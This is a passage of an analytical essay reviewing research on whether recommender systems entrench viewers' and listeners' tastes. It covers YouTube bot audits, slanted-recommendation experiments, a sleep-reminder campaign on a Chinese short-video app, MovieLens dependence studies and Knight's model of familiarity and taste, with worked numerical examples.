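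This might happen because, in the Netflix model, a recommender with an uncertain estimate of a viewer's taste defaults to titles with general appeal. But when Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored videos by popularity instead of partisanship, they found no consistent effect in either direction, so YouTube apparently wasn't pulling these viewers towards hits.

They also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when a viewer's taste changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the homepage further but not the sidebar. So a viewer whose taste changes can change their recommendations fairly quickly, though this is harder for a person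 than for a bot, because a person may be tempted to watch the old videos while they still appear.

The panel covered only desktop computers, and the bots watched videos at faster than normal speed. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce views of what it called borderline content, so Tufekci's description could have been accurate when she wrote it. Results may also differ on other platforms. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), which also used bots, found the partisan skew described in its title.

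### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Bots have no opinions to change, so Liu, Hu and colleagues ran experiments on people for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a starting video. They then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations, and took another survey right afterwards. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and the researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations.

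Some participants, chosen at random, got balanced lists, with two videos from each side of the debate. The others got slanted lists, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other side. Everyone could choose any video on their list. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a side the researchers picked at random.

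The slanted lists increased the share of videos that people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives. Neither increase is larger than the 12 points the lists would have produced if people had chosen at random. Because the slant depends on the last video watched, someone choosing at random has a 75% chance of staying on the starting side at the first choice, then about 63%, 56% and 53%, for an average of 62%, compared with 50% for balanced lists. What people saw clearly affected what they watched, but there is no sign that it set off a spiral. People's own leanings also mattered, since with either kind of list, liberals and conservatives chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance.

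The effects on attitudes were much smaller. Liu and colleagues combined the survey answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted lists had a detectable effect in only two comparisons, both in the same minimum wage experiment. They moved conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, and the starting video had a detectable effect on some moderates. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The two versions had indistinguishable effects on opinion, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

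Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is now on those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for claims about large and rapid effects. But the more serious worry is about months or years of personalised recommendations, and these participants had 23 minutes of non-personalised ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out long-term effects.

The null result on political attitudes is also weak evidence about whether a recommender could change cultural tastes. Most adults have heard the arguments about gun control many times and may have a party whose position they share. A taste for an unfamiliar style of music, such as drone metal, may grow just from hearing it often, and this experiment didn't provide nearly that much repetition.

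The effect of the lists on viewing should carry over to culture, because it depends on little more than people choosing from what is in front of them. A less prominent result also comes close to testing taste. Among moderates who got balanced lists, those who started with a conservative video were as likely to choose liberal videos afterwards as those who started with a liberal one. Both groups had balanced options, so a difference would have suggested that watching one kind of video changes the appetite for more of it. The lack of a difference is only weak evidence against such a change, because one video is very little exposure.

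A cultural version would give people weeks of one genre and then offer them a balanced list. *WatchLens* (2026) presents a research platform that could support this. Its trial used 1,000 popular short videos in five categories and recommended either the category a person was watching or an even mix. People shown the mix returned to the home feed more often but left the site at about the same rate. Like most platform tests, the trial measured people's behavior during a session, not what they had come to like.

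Liu and colleagues' results on viewing time bear on the argument for entrenchment. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendation lists were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the lists were slanted. The researchers suspect the reason is that even the "moderates" in their sample leaned liberal. If so, a platform loses viewing when it pushes people away from what they like, much as downloads fell in the Music Lab experiment when the chart's order was reversed.

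### The sleep reminder that kept people up

The lists in Liu and colleagues' experiments followed a fixed rule, but a real feed continually learns from its viewers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied what a feed learned from a campaign to get people to put down their phones.

One of China's largest short-video apps had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and ended for each user once a clip had appeared. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of it.

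Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who had the boost with 100,000 who didn't. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Measured by week, the increase in night use was 13.8% in the campaign week, 6.9% a week later and 3.6% in the eighth week after that. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

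These are averages over the whole boosted group, most of whom never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that night use rose by 93%. They calculate that increase relative to the average night use of all users, including the third who never opened the app at night during the campaign, so the true figure is probably much lower. The effect is still surprisingly large for one short clip. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with popular creators, viewing time changed by only 1.34%.

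Luo and colleagues think the app's estimates of how much some users liked celebrity videos were too low. The app rarely showed them any, so it rarely got data that could correct those estimates, just as the service in the two-song example never learned about song B. When the campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded, and the recommender began showing them more of what such viewers tend to like. The researchers call this forced exploration.

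Their model makes the argument more precise. A group of users has a true liking $\theta$ for celebrity videos, and the system's estimate of it is $m_0$. The system sets the share of such videos in the feed equal to its estimate, and people watch more when that share is closer to $\theta$. New data move the estimate some fraction $\omega$ of the way towards the truth. Changing the recommendation policy has a cost, so the system does it only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold $\Delta$:

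$$\omega\,|\theta - m_0| > \Delta.$$

If the movement is smaller, the system is in what Luo and colleagues call the inaction zone and keeps its old policy.

For example, suppose $\theta$ is 0.6, $m_0$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 0.1. Ordinary viewing includes so few celebrity videos that $\omega$ is 0.1. The estimate would then move by 0.04, which is less than $\Delta$, so the feed wouldn't change and could stay wrong indefinitely. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the system doubles the share of celebrity videos to 0.4. The feed keeps its new mix after the campaign ends and people watch more, although their taste was 0.6 throughout.

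### Did the system learn, or did the viewers change?

The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's estimates, so they inferred this process from its effects. If the clips had simply been a novelty, the extra viewing should have ended when the clips did. Novelty also wouldn't explain the other changes in the feed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations than of the comparison group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, and for cars 1.8% smaller. Across 38 categories, the gains tended to be larger for those that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. Persuasion doesn't easily explain this pattern either, because a message about going to bed gives viewers no particular reason to watch anime.

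But the new mix may have a simpler explanation, because the app takes the time of day into account when it ranks videos. If the boosted group were awake later, their feeds would contain more of what the app usually shows at night, which could well be more games and fewer cars. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out. If the app had been undersupplying celebrity videos, it is also odd that their share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games.

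Luo and colleagues' main concern is the possibility that the clips worked as advertisements, making people want more celebrity content. To test this, they separated what the app recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. People watched recommended videos more often in almost every category. If the clips were advertising celebrity content, this increase should have been more reliable in celebrity-related categories, but it wasn't. The researchers think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. The general rise could equally mean that people had become keener on the app, which the researchers admit they can't rule out. But people didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, and this counts against that explanation.

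Another of their tests is much weaker. The theory predicts the largest change for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the app's predictions about them were least certain. The estimates follow that pattern. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the middle groups, by 0.6% in the groups that had seen the least, and not at all in the group that had seen the most. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

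Habit is harder to dismiss. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,933 people, some of whom were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Combining the experiment with an economic model, the Hamilton Project attributes about 31% of participants' social media use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. A week of late nights could likewise have led to more late nights. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would make people repeat their old viewing, not reshape their feeds across dozens of categories. But habit might have kept people up late, and the later hours might have changed what they saw.

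The way the effect faded also fits habit quite well. In the model, the system's corrections are permanent, but about three quarters of the increase in night use had disappeared by the eighth week. The comparison group may have been catching up, because the app trains on everyone's data and could have applied what it learned from the campaign to that group too. The researchers mention this kind of spillover as a reason to treat their estimates as lower bounds.

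An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, provides some evidence on the other side. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that people paid to stop using the app for four weeks showed no significant change in use afterwards, while people paid to turn off personalisation for the same period did use it less. If people used the app mainly out of habit, four weeks away should have reduced their use. But those who turned off personalisation also came to think less of Douyin, so their lower use may reflect that change of opinion rather than what the recommender had or hadn't learned.

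Gong, Li and colleagues claim in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* that feeds change a preference. They report that people became more patient when personalised short-video recommendations were off, and that the effect was concentrated among men. Patience is very different from a taste in films or music, but the result is a reason not to assume that preferences stay fixed.

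Even if Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the recommender may have discovered demand for things that people would not value on reflection. Someone who watches game clips at 3 a.m. may wish they had gone to bed. The campaign was meant to help them stop, but it improved the app's estimate of what would keep them watching.

### Why one history faded and another lasted

On YouTube, bots with a far-right history switched to centrist videos, and after about 30 videos the sidebar no longer reflected that history. On the Chinese app, where the average user watches about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each, a single sleep reminder seems to have altered people's feeds for two months. The platforms differ, but so did the viewers' later behavior. The bots never went back, so everything they watched after the switch contradicted their old history. The people who had seen the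 sleep reminder could keep watching the new mix, and each video they watched gave the recommender more data in favor of supplying it. A brief input may therefore have a lasting effect on supply only if viewers keep choosing what it brings.

That would limit entrenchment, since a feed couldn't hold people to something they had stopped watching. Luo and colleagues' result also suggests that a live service can get stuck in something close to a self-confirming equilibrium, and that a small change can get it out. But this change increased viewing, so the company had reason to keep it by its usual measures of success. It would have no such reason to keep a change that left people more satisfied but less inclined to watch.

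To find out whether the lasting change was in the recommender or in the viewers, a platform could erase the viewing histories of a random half of the boosted group when the campaign ended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues erased their bots' viewing histories between experiments. If the extra night use stopped only in the half with erased histories, it must have depended on what the recommender had learned about the viewers. If it continued equally in both halves, the campaign had probably changed the viewers' habits or tastes.

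## MovieLens: whether relying on recommendations stops people learning their own taste

A viewer can come to depend on a recommender even if her tastes and habits stay the same. If it always gives her good suggestions, she may never try enough different films to learn what she likes, and would then choose badly without it. The evidence on this comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial film recommendation site run by the GroupLens lab at the University of Minnesota. Users rate films they have watched elsewhere, and the site predicts how much they would like films they haven't seen.

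### An experiment within each user's list

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with 1,006 MovieLens users. (Aridor also worked on both Netflix studies.) For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the ranking three films at a time, randomly putting one in each of three groups, so the groups had similar predicted ratings. MovieLens recommended films only from the recommendation group. In short surveys, it asked users about films from that group and from an "exposure-only" group. It neither recommended films from the control group nor asked about them.

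The surveys showed the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, users predicted the rating they would give it and said how sure they were. These answers show what people believe about a film before they watch it, which a viewing log can't. Asking about a film also draws attention to it without suggesting that the user would like it. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of attention by comparing exposure-only films with control films, and the added effect of a recommendation by comparing recommended films with exposure-only films.

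MovieLens can't observe what people watch, so the researchers measured viewing in two ways. One counted any new rating. The stricter one counted a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date during the experiment. The table covers films shown to users in surveys or recommendations, and the films randomised alongside them.

| Share of films watched | Stricter measure | Any new rating |
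|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

(The paper's introduction measures the 1.8-point effect of recommendation from the control group, which would put the 3.2% at 3.0%.)

Attention accounts for only a tenth of the total effect by the stricter measure and nearly half by the looser one. The stricter measure is more believable because the survey asked people to rate any film they had already seen, so the looser one probably includes films they had watched long before.

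### Attention or information?

The rest of the effect may come from attention rather than information, because a recommended film appeared at the top of the home page, perhaps on several visits, and so may have been noticed more than a film in a survey. Users' stated beliefs help distinguish the two explanations, but the direct changes in those beliefs were small. On average, recommending a film made people no surer about it and brought their expected rating no closer to the site's prediction. It did both for people who had been unsure, but even among the least sure, the expected rating moved only about 0.05 stars closer. These figures may understate the effect, because people who were persuaded to watch the film dropped out of the comparison.

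Recommendations also led people to look up films. The chance that someone opened a film's details page was 1.2% without a recommendation and 4.5 percentage points higher with one, while a survey question alone made no difference. Part of that increase must come from convenience, since the survey, unlike the recommendations, didn't link to the page. But people who opened the page became surer about the film, and their expected ratings moved about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction.

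*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, concludes that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced users. Even those users had rated more than 100 films, because the researchers invited only people who had. The balance may also be different on Netflix, where convenience probably matters more because a recommended title can be played with one click.

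The distinction matters for the second step in the argument for entrenchment, that consumption changes what people want. Someone who learns that she would probably enjoy a film will be keener to see it, even though her taste hasn't changed. In a viewing log, this learning could look like a change in taste.

People were also more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched, but not about films that resembled ones the site had only recommended. These are correlations, but they suggest that people learn their tastes by watching films rather than by reading recommendations.

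### Four thrillers or two musicals

In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo base their argument about dependence on the same idea. In their model, a viewer knows some of a film's features in advance, such as its genre, but discovers others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. She is also unsure how much she cares about each feature. The recommender has other people's ratings, which reflect the hidden features too. It can also describe her taste with a few factors that many viewers share, so it has less to learn about her taste than she does.

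The model compares a "self-exploring" viewer, who chooses for herself, with a dependent one, who always watches what the recommender suggests. Their true tastes never change, and both learn from each film in the same way. In a simplified case where every film belongs to a single genre, a viewer's uncertainty $v_n$ about a genre after watching $n$ films in it is

$$\frac{1}{v_n} = \frac{1}{v_0} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2},$$

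where $v_0$ is her initial uncertainty and $\sigma$ is how much her enjoyment varies from film to film for reasons unrelated to genre.

Suppose a viewer enjoys thrillers half a star more than the average film and musicals half a star less, but doesn't know it yet. Let $v_0$ be 1 and $\sigma$ be 0.5. If she chooses on her own and watches two of each, her uncertainty about each genre falls to 0.11. If she instead watches four thrillers suggested by a recommender that has already estimated her taste from similar viewers, her uncertainty about thrillers falls to 0.06, but her uncertainty about musicals stays at 1.

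Rafieian and Zuo measure the results with two kinds of regret:

$$\text{Regret} = E\sum_t \left[u(A^*) - u(A_t)\right], \qquad \text{Counterfactual regret} = E\sum_t \left[u(A^*) - u(\tilde{A}_t)\right].$$

Here $u$ is the viewer's enjoyment, $A^*$ is the best film available and $A_t$ is the one she watches. $\tilde{A}_t$ is the one she would have chosen if the recommender had been unavailable for that one choice. Regret measures how much less she enjoys the film she watches than she would the best one, and counterfactual regret measures the same shortfall for the film she would have chosen alone.

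In the example, the viewer likes each musical one star less than a thriller. After four films, the self-exploring viewer has a regret of two stars and the dependent viewer has none. To model what happens if the recommender then disappears for an evening, Rafieian and Zuo assume that people choose by Thompson sampling. The viewer makes a random guess at her taste for each option, within the range she considers plausible, and picks the option with the highest guess. If their ratings so far have matched their true tastes exactly, the self-exploring viewer now picks a musical about 3% of the time and the dependent one about 32%. Their counterfactual regrets for that evening are therefore 0.03 and 0.32 stars.

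### Why the advantage keeps growing

Following the recommender is rational in this model even for a viewer who knows her own taste perfectly, because she still can't see a film's hidden features. Let $g$ be the average difference in enjoyment between the best film and the best one she could identify from the visible features. Over $T$ films, the dependent viewer's total gain over the self-exploring one is at least

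$$gT - \sqrt{2\sigma^2 r H T},$$

where $r$ is the number of shared factors and $H$ is the recommender's initial uncertainty about which film she would like best. The first term is what she loses through the hidden features, and the second is a limit on what the recommender's early mistakes can cost. Since $T$ grows faster than its square root, the gain must eventually become positive and keep rising.

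Rafieian and Zuo take $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 40$ from earlier work on film recommendations. If the catalogue has 1,000 films, the recommender starts with no information about which is best ($H = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$), and $g$ is half a star, the formula guarantees a gain after about 550 films. The total gain is at least 128 stars after 1,000 films and 474 after 2,000. These are worst-case figures, so the gain could begin much sooner.

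The result depends on the assumption that a viewer who explores alone has no outside help. Real viewers can learn about a film's hidden qualities from friends and critics, as they did before recommenders existed. The growing gain therefore comes from access to other people's experience, and a recommender is only one way to get it.

### Testing the argument on old ratings

Rafieian and Zuo tested the argument on a public set of about a million MovieLens ratings. From its 6,040 users, they chose 400 who had each rated over 420 films, then randomly set aside 20 of each user's rated films. A matrix factorisation recommender learned from the user's other ratings, one at a time, and picked the film from those 20 with the highest predicted rating. Because the user had already rated all 20, the researchers could measure regret from real ratings instead of predicted ones.

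The recommender soon chose better than a simulated viewer who knew her own taste from the start, and it kept that advantage. Viewers who relied on it had low regret but learned less about their tastes than viewers who started with the same beliefs and explored on their own. They would also have chosen worse by themselves, as measured by their higher counterfactual regret.

The recommender's advantage over the simulated viewer is weak evidence that recommenders know people better than they know themselves. The viewer's "own taste" was a statistical fit of a real person's ratings to 50 common descriptive tags and each film's average rating. A real person may also know the director, have seen the trailer or be in the mood for a particular kind of film. A better test would compare the recommender's predictions with people's own. GroupLens' *MovieLens belief 2024* (2024) could help, because it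 contains users' expected ratings of unseen films, collected from March 2023 to May 2024.

How much a viewer loses by not learning also depends on Thompson sampling. In the example, the dependent viewer picks a musical so often because Thompson sampling makes her experiment when she is unsure. A more cautious viewer would stick to thrillers, which is the right choice, and lose nothing. The experiment by Aridor and colleagues suggests that people often are cautious. At the same expected rating, users were about 3 percentage points less likely to watch the films they were least sure about than the films they were most sure about.

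Cautious people might not learn much about their own taste without recommendations either. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulated users who chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced this narrowing, though they also made users more like one another. If real viewers behave this way, comparing them with people who experiment eagerly exaggerates how much a recommender stops them from learning.

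Both viewers in the model also watch the same number of films, so a recommendation can only replace a film the viewer would have chosen herself. On a real service, a recommendation may lead her to try an extra title, as the improved recommender did at Netflix, and so to learn more about her taste.

### Dependence without manipulation

Despite these weaknesses, the argument shows how a system could entrench itself without changing anyone's taste or giving anyone bad advice. In the example, the dependent viewer would lose 0.32 stars on her first evening without the recommender. The self-exploring viewer would lose 0.03 stars by choosing for herself that evening, so 0.03 stars of the dependent viewer's loss reflect the recommender's quality, and the other 0.29 come from having followed it. This supports the third link, because following the recommender makes people rely on it more, and part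 of the fourth, because losing more by leaving helps keep the system in use. The increased reliance at Netflix is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

The viewer's dependence on the recommender isn't yet lock-in, because lock-in requires a better alternative. After four films the dependent viewer is two stars ahead. If she stopped using the recommender and lost 0.29 stars an evening, it would take about seven evenings to cancel that lead. She would also be learning during those evenings, and watching a single musical would cut her uncertainty about the genre from 1 to 0.2. Counterfactual regret leaves out this recovery because it removes the recommender for only one choice at a time.

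Lock-in could still arise if the recommender got worse. A viewer who doesn't know her own taste may not notice that a platform has begun to favour its own productions, and she might return to it after a few bad choices of her own. Rafieian and Zuo worry about this vulnerability to manipulation, although their model assumes that the recommender's objective matches the viewer's. But she could follow a competitor's suggestions without knowing her taste, so this dependence ties viewers to recommendations more than to any one company, though they may have other reasons not to switch.

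### Switching the recommender off at random

Rafieian and Zuo propose turning the recommender off for a small, random share of choices. In their simulations, people learned almost as much about their tastes as viewers who explored on their own, and lost only a little welfare. If the recommender were off one evening in ten and a viewer's own choices were half a star worse, she would lose an average of 0.05 stars per film. In return, she would be better prepared if the service closed or got worse. People could also do this themselves by occasionally ignoring the recommendations.

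A company has less reason to replace its recommendations with a plain popularity ranking on random days. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that a permanent switch would reduce Netflix's viewing days by about 12%, so switching on a random tenth of days would reduce them by about 1.2% if the other days were unaffected. That loss is more than five times what Netflix gained from its improvements in the holdback experiment, and the main benefit would be that customers needed the recommender less. The company would, however, get some data on what people choose without the recommender's influence.

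Rafieian and Zuo's study didn't take recommendations away from anyone, so it can't show how real people would cope without them. The experiments that withdrew personalised recommendations on Spotify and Douyin come closer, but their results concern how people used the services rather than how well they chose for themselves.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving a random half of new MovieLens users recommendations for a year and the other half only a search box. They could then withdraw the recommendations and ask everyone to rate the films they chose next. If following recommendations had kept people from learning their own tastes, the group that had received them would at first rate their chosen films lower than the search-only group rated theirs. The time they took to catch up would show how long the dependence lasted.

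## A model in which accurate predictions keep unfamiliar music unheard

In Rafieian and Zuo's model, a viewer's tastes are fixed, but she may never discover them. Some tastes, however, may develop only after a person has heard a style many times. In a 2026 paper for the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, modelled what happens when a recommender controls whether people hear a style that often.

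Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began in the Bronx in 1973, when DJ Kool Herc looped the percussion breaks from funk records at a party. "Rapper's Delight" showed in 1979 that the music could sell, but Black radio stations were reluctant to play it for years, and hip-hop took two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight imagines a recommender controlling all music discovery in 1978. It recommends early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk, gets a poor response and stops. Its prediction that these listeners wouldn't enjoy the next hip-hop track is accurate, but they might have come to love the music if they had kept hearing it.

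### Familiarity helps, then hurts

The model starts from what Becker and Murphy (1988), in Knight's account, called "consumption capital", the idea that past exposure to something increases a person's future enjoyment of it. In their model, enjoyment always rises with familiarity, but Knight has it rise up to a point and then fall, in an inverted U. He bases this shape on psychological research into novelty and repetition, and on the common experience of tiring of an overplayed song.

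This makes engagement hard to interpret. How often people play a style may reflect how good it is or just how much of it they've already heard.

For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a listener's enjoyment of a style is

$$u = q + 4K - K^2,$$

where $q$ is the style's quality and $K$ is the listener's familiarity with it. $K$ rises by one in each round when the platform plays the style and falls by one, though never below zero, in each round when it doesn't. Familiarity adds 3 points at $K=1$, 4 points at $K=2$ and 3 points at $K=3$. At $K=4$ it adds nothing, and beyond that it makes the style less enjoyable than if the listener had never heard it.

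The listener already knows two styles, D and E, which both have $q=0$ and $K=3$. A third style, H, is better but unfamiliar, with $q=2$ and $K=0$.

### A platform that looks one round ahead

Knight describes two ways a platform can go wrong. One is myopia, in which the platform understands exactly how familiarity works but judges its choices over too short a period.

In the illustration, an extremely myopic platform plays whichever style the listener would enjoy most in the current round. D and E start at 3 and H at 2, so it plays D. D then becomes stale while E improves with a rest, so the platform plays E next. By the third round, D and E are both back at 3. The table compares this platform with one that plays H every time.

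| Round | Myopic platform plays | Enjoyment | Running total | Enjoyment if H plays every time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | E | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | D | 3 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | E | 4 | 14 | 5 | 18 |

The myopic platform never plays H, because in every round it correctly predicts that H would score only 2. In the two-song example, a fair trial of song B would have revealed the mistake. Here H loses a one-round trial by 2 to 3, ties over two rounds, and comes out ahead only after a third.

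Knight argues that real platforms are in this position because their tests usually last weeks or months, while a taste for a genre develops over years or decades. He expects larger catalogues to make the problem worse, since a platform with plenty of familiar material can rotate it efficiently without trying anything else.

A platform that planned ahead would build up the listener's familiarity with H and then alternate H with D, playing each when its $K$ was 2. The listener's enjoyment would alternate between 6 and 4, an average of 5, compared with 3.5 on the myopic platform. No schedule can sustain a higher average, because any style that fills more than half the rounds gets steadily staler. If the platform played only H, for example, H's score would drop to 2 in the fifth round and −3 in the sixth.

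### A platform that thinks taste is fixed

The other failure is what Knight calls causal misspecification. The platform treats engagement as a measure of a style's fixed quality and doesn't account for how its own recommendations have affected the style's familiarity, and so how enjoyable it is. It can then settle into a self-confirming equilibrium.

In general terms, let $m_i$ be the platform's estimate of how much people enjoy style $i$. The estimates are self-confirming if

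$$m_i = E\left[u_i \mid \text{the platform acts on its estimates}\right]$$

for every style that it still plays. The condition says nothing about styles the platform has dropped, so those estimates can be as wrong as they like. It also says nothing about how a style would score on a different schedule, so the platform can be badly wrong even about music it plays constantly.

Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a case of this, called straddling, in Knight's model. The platform plays a high-quality item until people are sick of it, and plays a low-quality one just often enough to confirm that it isn't very good. It never learns that a rest would restore people's enjoyment of the better item.

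The formula above can reproduce this. Suppose the platform alternates H with a weaker style, L, which has $q=-2$. If it always plays H when $K$ is 4 and L when $K$ is 2, each gives the listener exactly 2 points of enjoyment every time. The platform concludes that both styles are worth 2 and has no reason to change anything. Its forecasts are always correct, but H would score 6 after two more rounds of rest.

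Occasional tests don't necessarily help. If the platform plays H for one round, returns to D and E for a while and then tries H again, H will score 2 each time, because the listener will have lost the little familiarity they gained. Each test therefore confirms the platform's estimate that H is worth 2. According to Dolan, Knight proves that a platform with this misunderstanding eventually stops exploring altogether.

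Knight suggests that superhero films may have followed a similar course. The success of Marvel's films produced data that justified making more of them, until audiences had had enough. Apart from 2020, when the pandemic closed many cinemas, 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film passed $700 million worldwide. But the later films may have been worse, or people may have been going to the cinema less. Studios decide what to make as well as what to promote, so the example is more about supply than recommendation.

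The model assumes the second link in the argument for entrenchment, that consumption changes what people want, and uses it to explain how familiar styles could become locked in even though a better alternative exists. But it doesn't support the third link in its usual form, because overplaying makes the platform's own results worse. The familiar styles survive because the platform can't measure what it is losing, much as a site that had shown everyone Music Lab's inverted chart could not have detected the lost downloads.

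### Why some mistakes help

In Knight's model, a less accurate recommender can leave listeners better off in the long run. Their welfare rises and then falls as prediction errors increase. Moderate errors give listeners a break from overplayed music and a chance to grow to like unfamiliar music, while large errors make the recommendations nearly useless. Dolan reports that Knight supported the proofs with simulations of 1,000 trials, and that the benefit of errors was clearer with three or more items to choose from.

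In the illustration, suppose the myopic platform plays H by mistake in the first round. The listener gets only 2 points of enjoyment from it, but H's familiarity rises to 1 while D's and E's fall to 2. H would now score 5 and the others 4, so the platform chooses H again without another mistake. It goes on to overplay H, and enjoyment over the first seven rounds is 2, 5, 6, 5, 2, 0 and 3. After that the platform alternates H with D, for 5 and 3 points, so the one error has raised the long-run average from 3.5 to 4.

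The average stays close to 4 if mistakes are rare but falls to about 1.7 if the platform chooses entirely at random, because each style then gets only a third of the rounds and loses familiarity in the rest.

The same mistake wouldn't help a platform designed as if taste were fixed. It would record a 2 for H and go back to the music it usually recommends. In this illustration, the platform would have to make several mistakes in a row before its data showed that H improves with repetition. Scattered mistakes could add up if familiarity faded more slowly, so the benefit of mistakes depends on how quickly people forget as well as on how often the platform makes them.

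Noise also works less well than planning, which raised the average to 5. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on errors. For example, a human editor might keep promoting a difficult record after a weak start. Knight recommends evaluating over longer periods, using models that track how familiar people are with each style, and committing to more exploration than seems worthwhile in the short run.

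The illustration is not a reason for Netflix or Spotify to make their predictions worse. The errors that help in it fall on H, the style nobody knows. Real recommenders that are short of data tend instead to recommend hits, which people probably know already, and Netflix's showed fewer hits as it became more accurate. Less accurate predictions might therefore bring listeners more music they already know, unless the platform deliberately made its errors random.

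### Listeners who adapt to what they get

Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, also model musical taste as something people learn. In their model, every encounter with music changes how a listener judges the next one, and that judgment balances the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. The model is broader than Knight's because it includes the influence of other listeners and of institutions that select music.

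In Di Matteo and Sacco's simulations, algorithmic curation sharply reduces the variety of music people hear once it passes a certain threshold. Listeners with more cultural capital, roughly meaning knowledge and experience of the arts, are better protected from this loss. When strong curation combines with strong pressure to conform, the supply of music also becomes less varied. Di Matteo and Sacco compare these predictions with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Because these countries also differ in size, language and musical tradition, the comparison can't isolate the effect of algorithms and is at best a check on whether the model is plausible.

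The two models differ in how the outcome can be judged. In Knight's model, listeners' enjoyment of each style changes, but the curve that relates enjoyment to familiarity stays the same, so one can say that they would have been happier with H. Di Matteo and Sacco argue that people's preferences adapt to an impoverished selection, and that economists therefore can't tell from people's choices whether a cultural market serves them well. Knight's platform might eventually detect a problem because its listeners got bored, but listeners who had learned to like a narrow selection might show no sign of one.

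### How much depends on the curve

Knight's results use no data from real listeners, so they are only as reliable as his assumptions about how people respond to repetition. Some evidence doesn't fit the inverted U. Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reports an analysis of a huge fan fiction archive, where readers consistently chose familiar stories over a balance of familiarity and novelty. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports an experiment in which every group of users engaged more with redundant and less diverse content.

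Neither finding is decisive. People who go looking for fan fiction have already decided they want more of something they know, and what people choose isn't always what they enjoy most. But if enjoyment did keep rising with familiarity, as in Becker and Murphy's model, nobody would get tired of D or E, and resting them would have no benefit. A myopic platform would still neglect H, because that failure depends only on the rising part of the curve. The claim that platforms miss unfamiliar music is therefore more robust than the claim that they bore people.

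Different assumptions can also reverse the result. In the filter-bubble simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations widen people's choices. They built it to explain an earlier finding by Nguyen and others that users' consumption narrowed over time even without recommendations. If listeners left to themselves would play D and E forever, even a myopic recommender might be an improvement.

The speed of change matters as much as the shape of the curve. A platform would discover H in a three-week test if a round in the illustration is a week, but no ordinary test would find it if a round is a year. Hip-hop took two decades to lead a national market, though a disco fan of 1978 might have come to like it in only a few months. Over those decades new listeners grew up, the music changed and record companies learned to sell it, so the genre's rise doesn't show how long one person took to like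 it.

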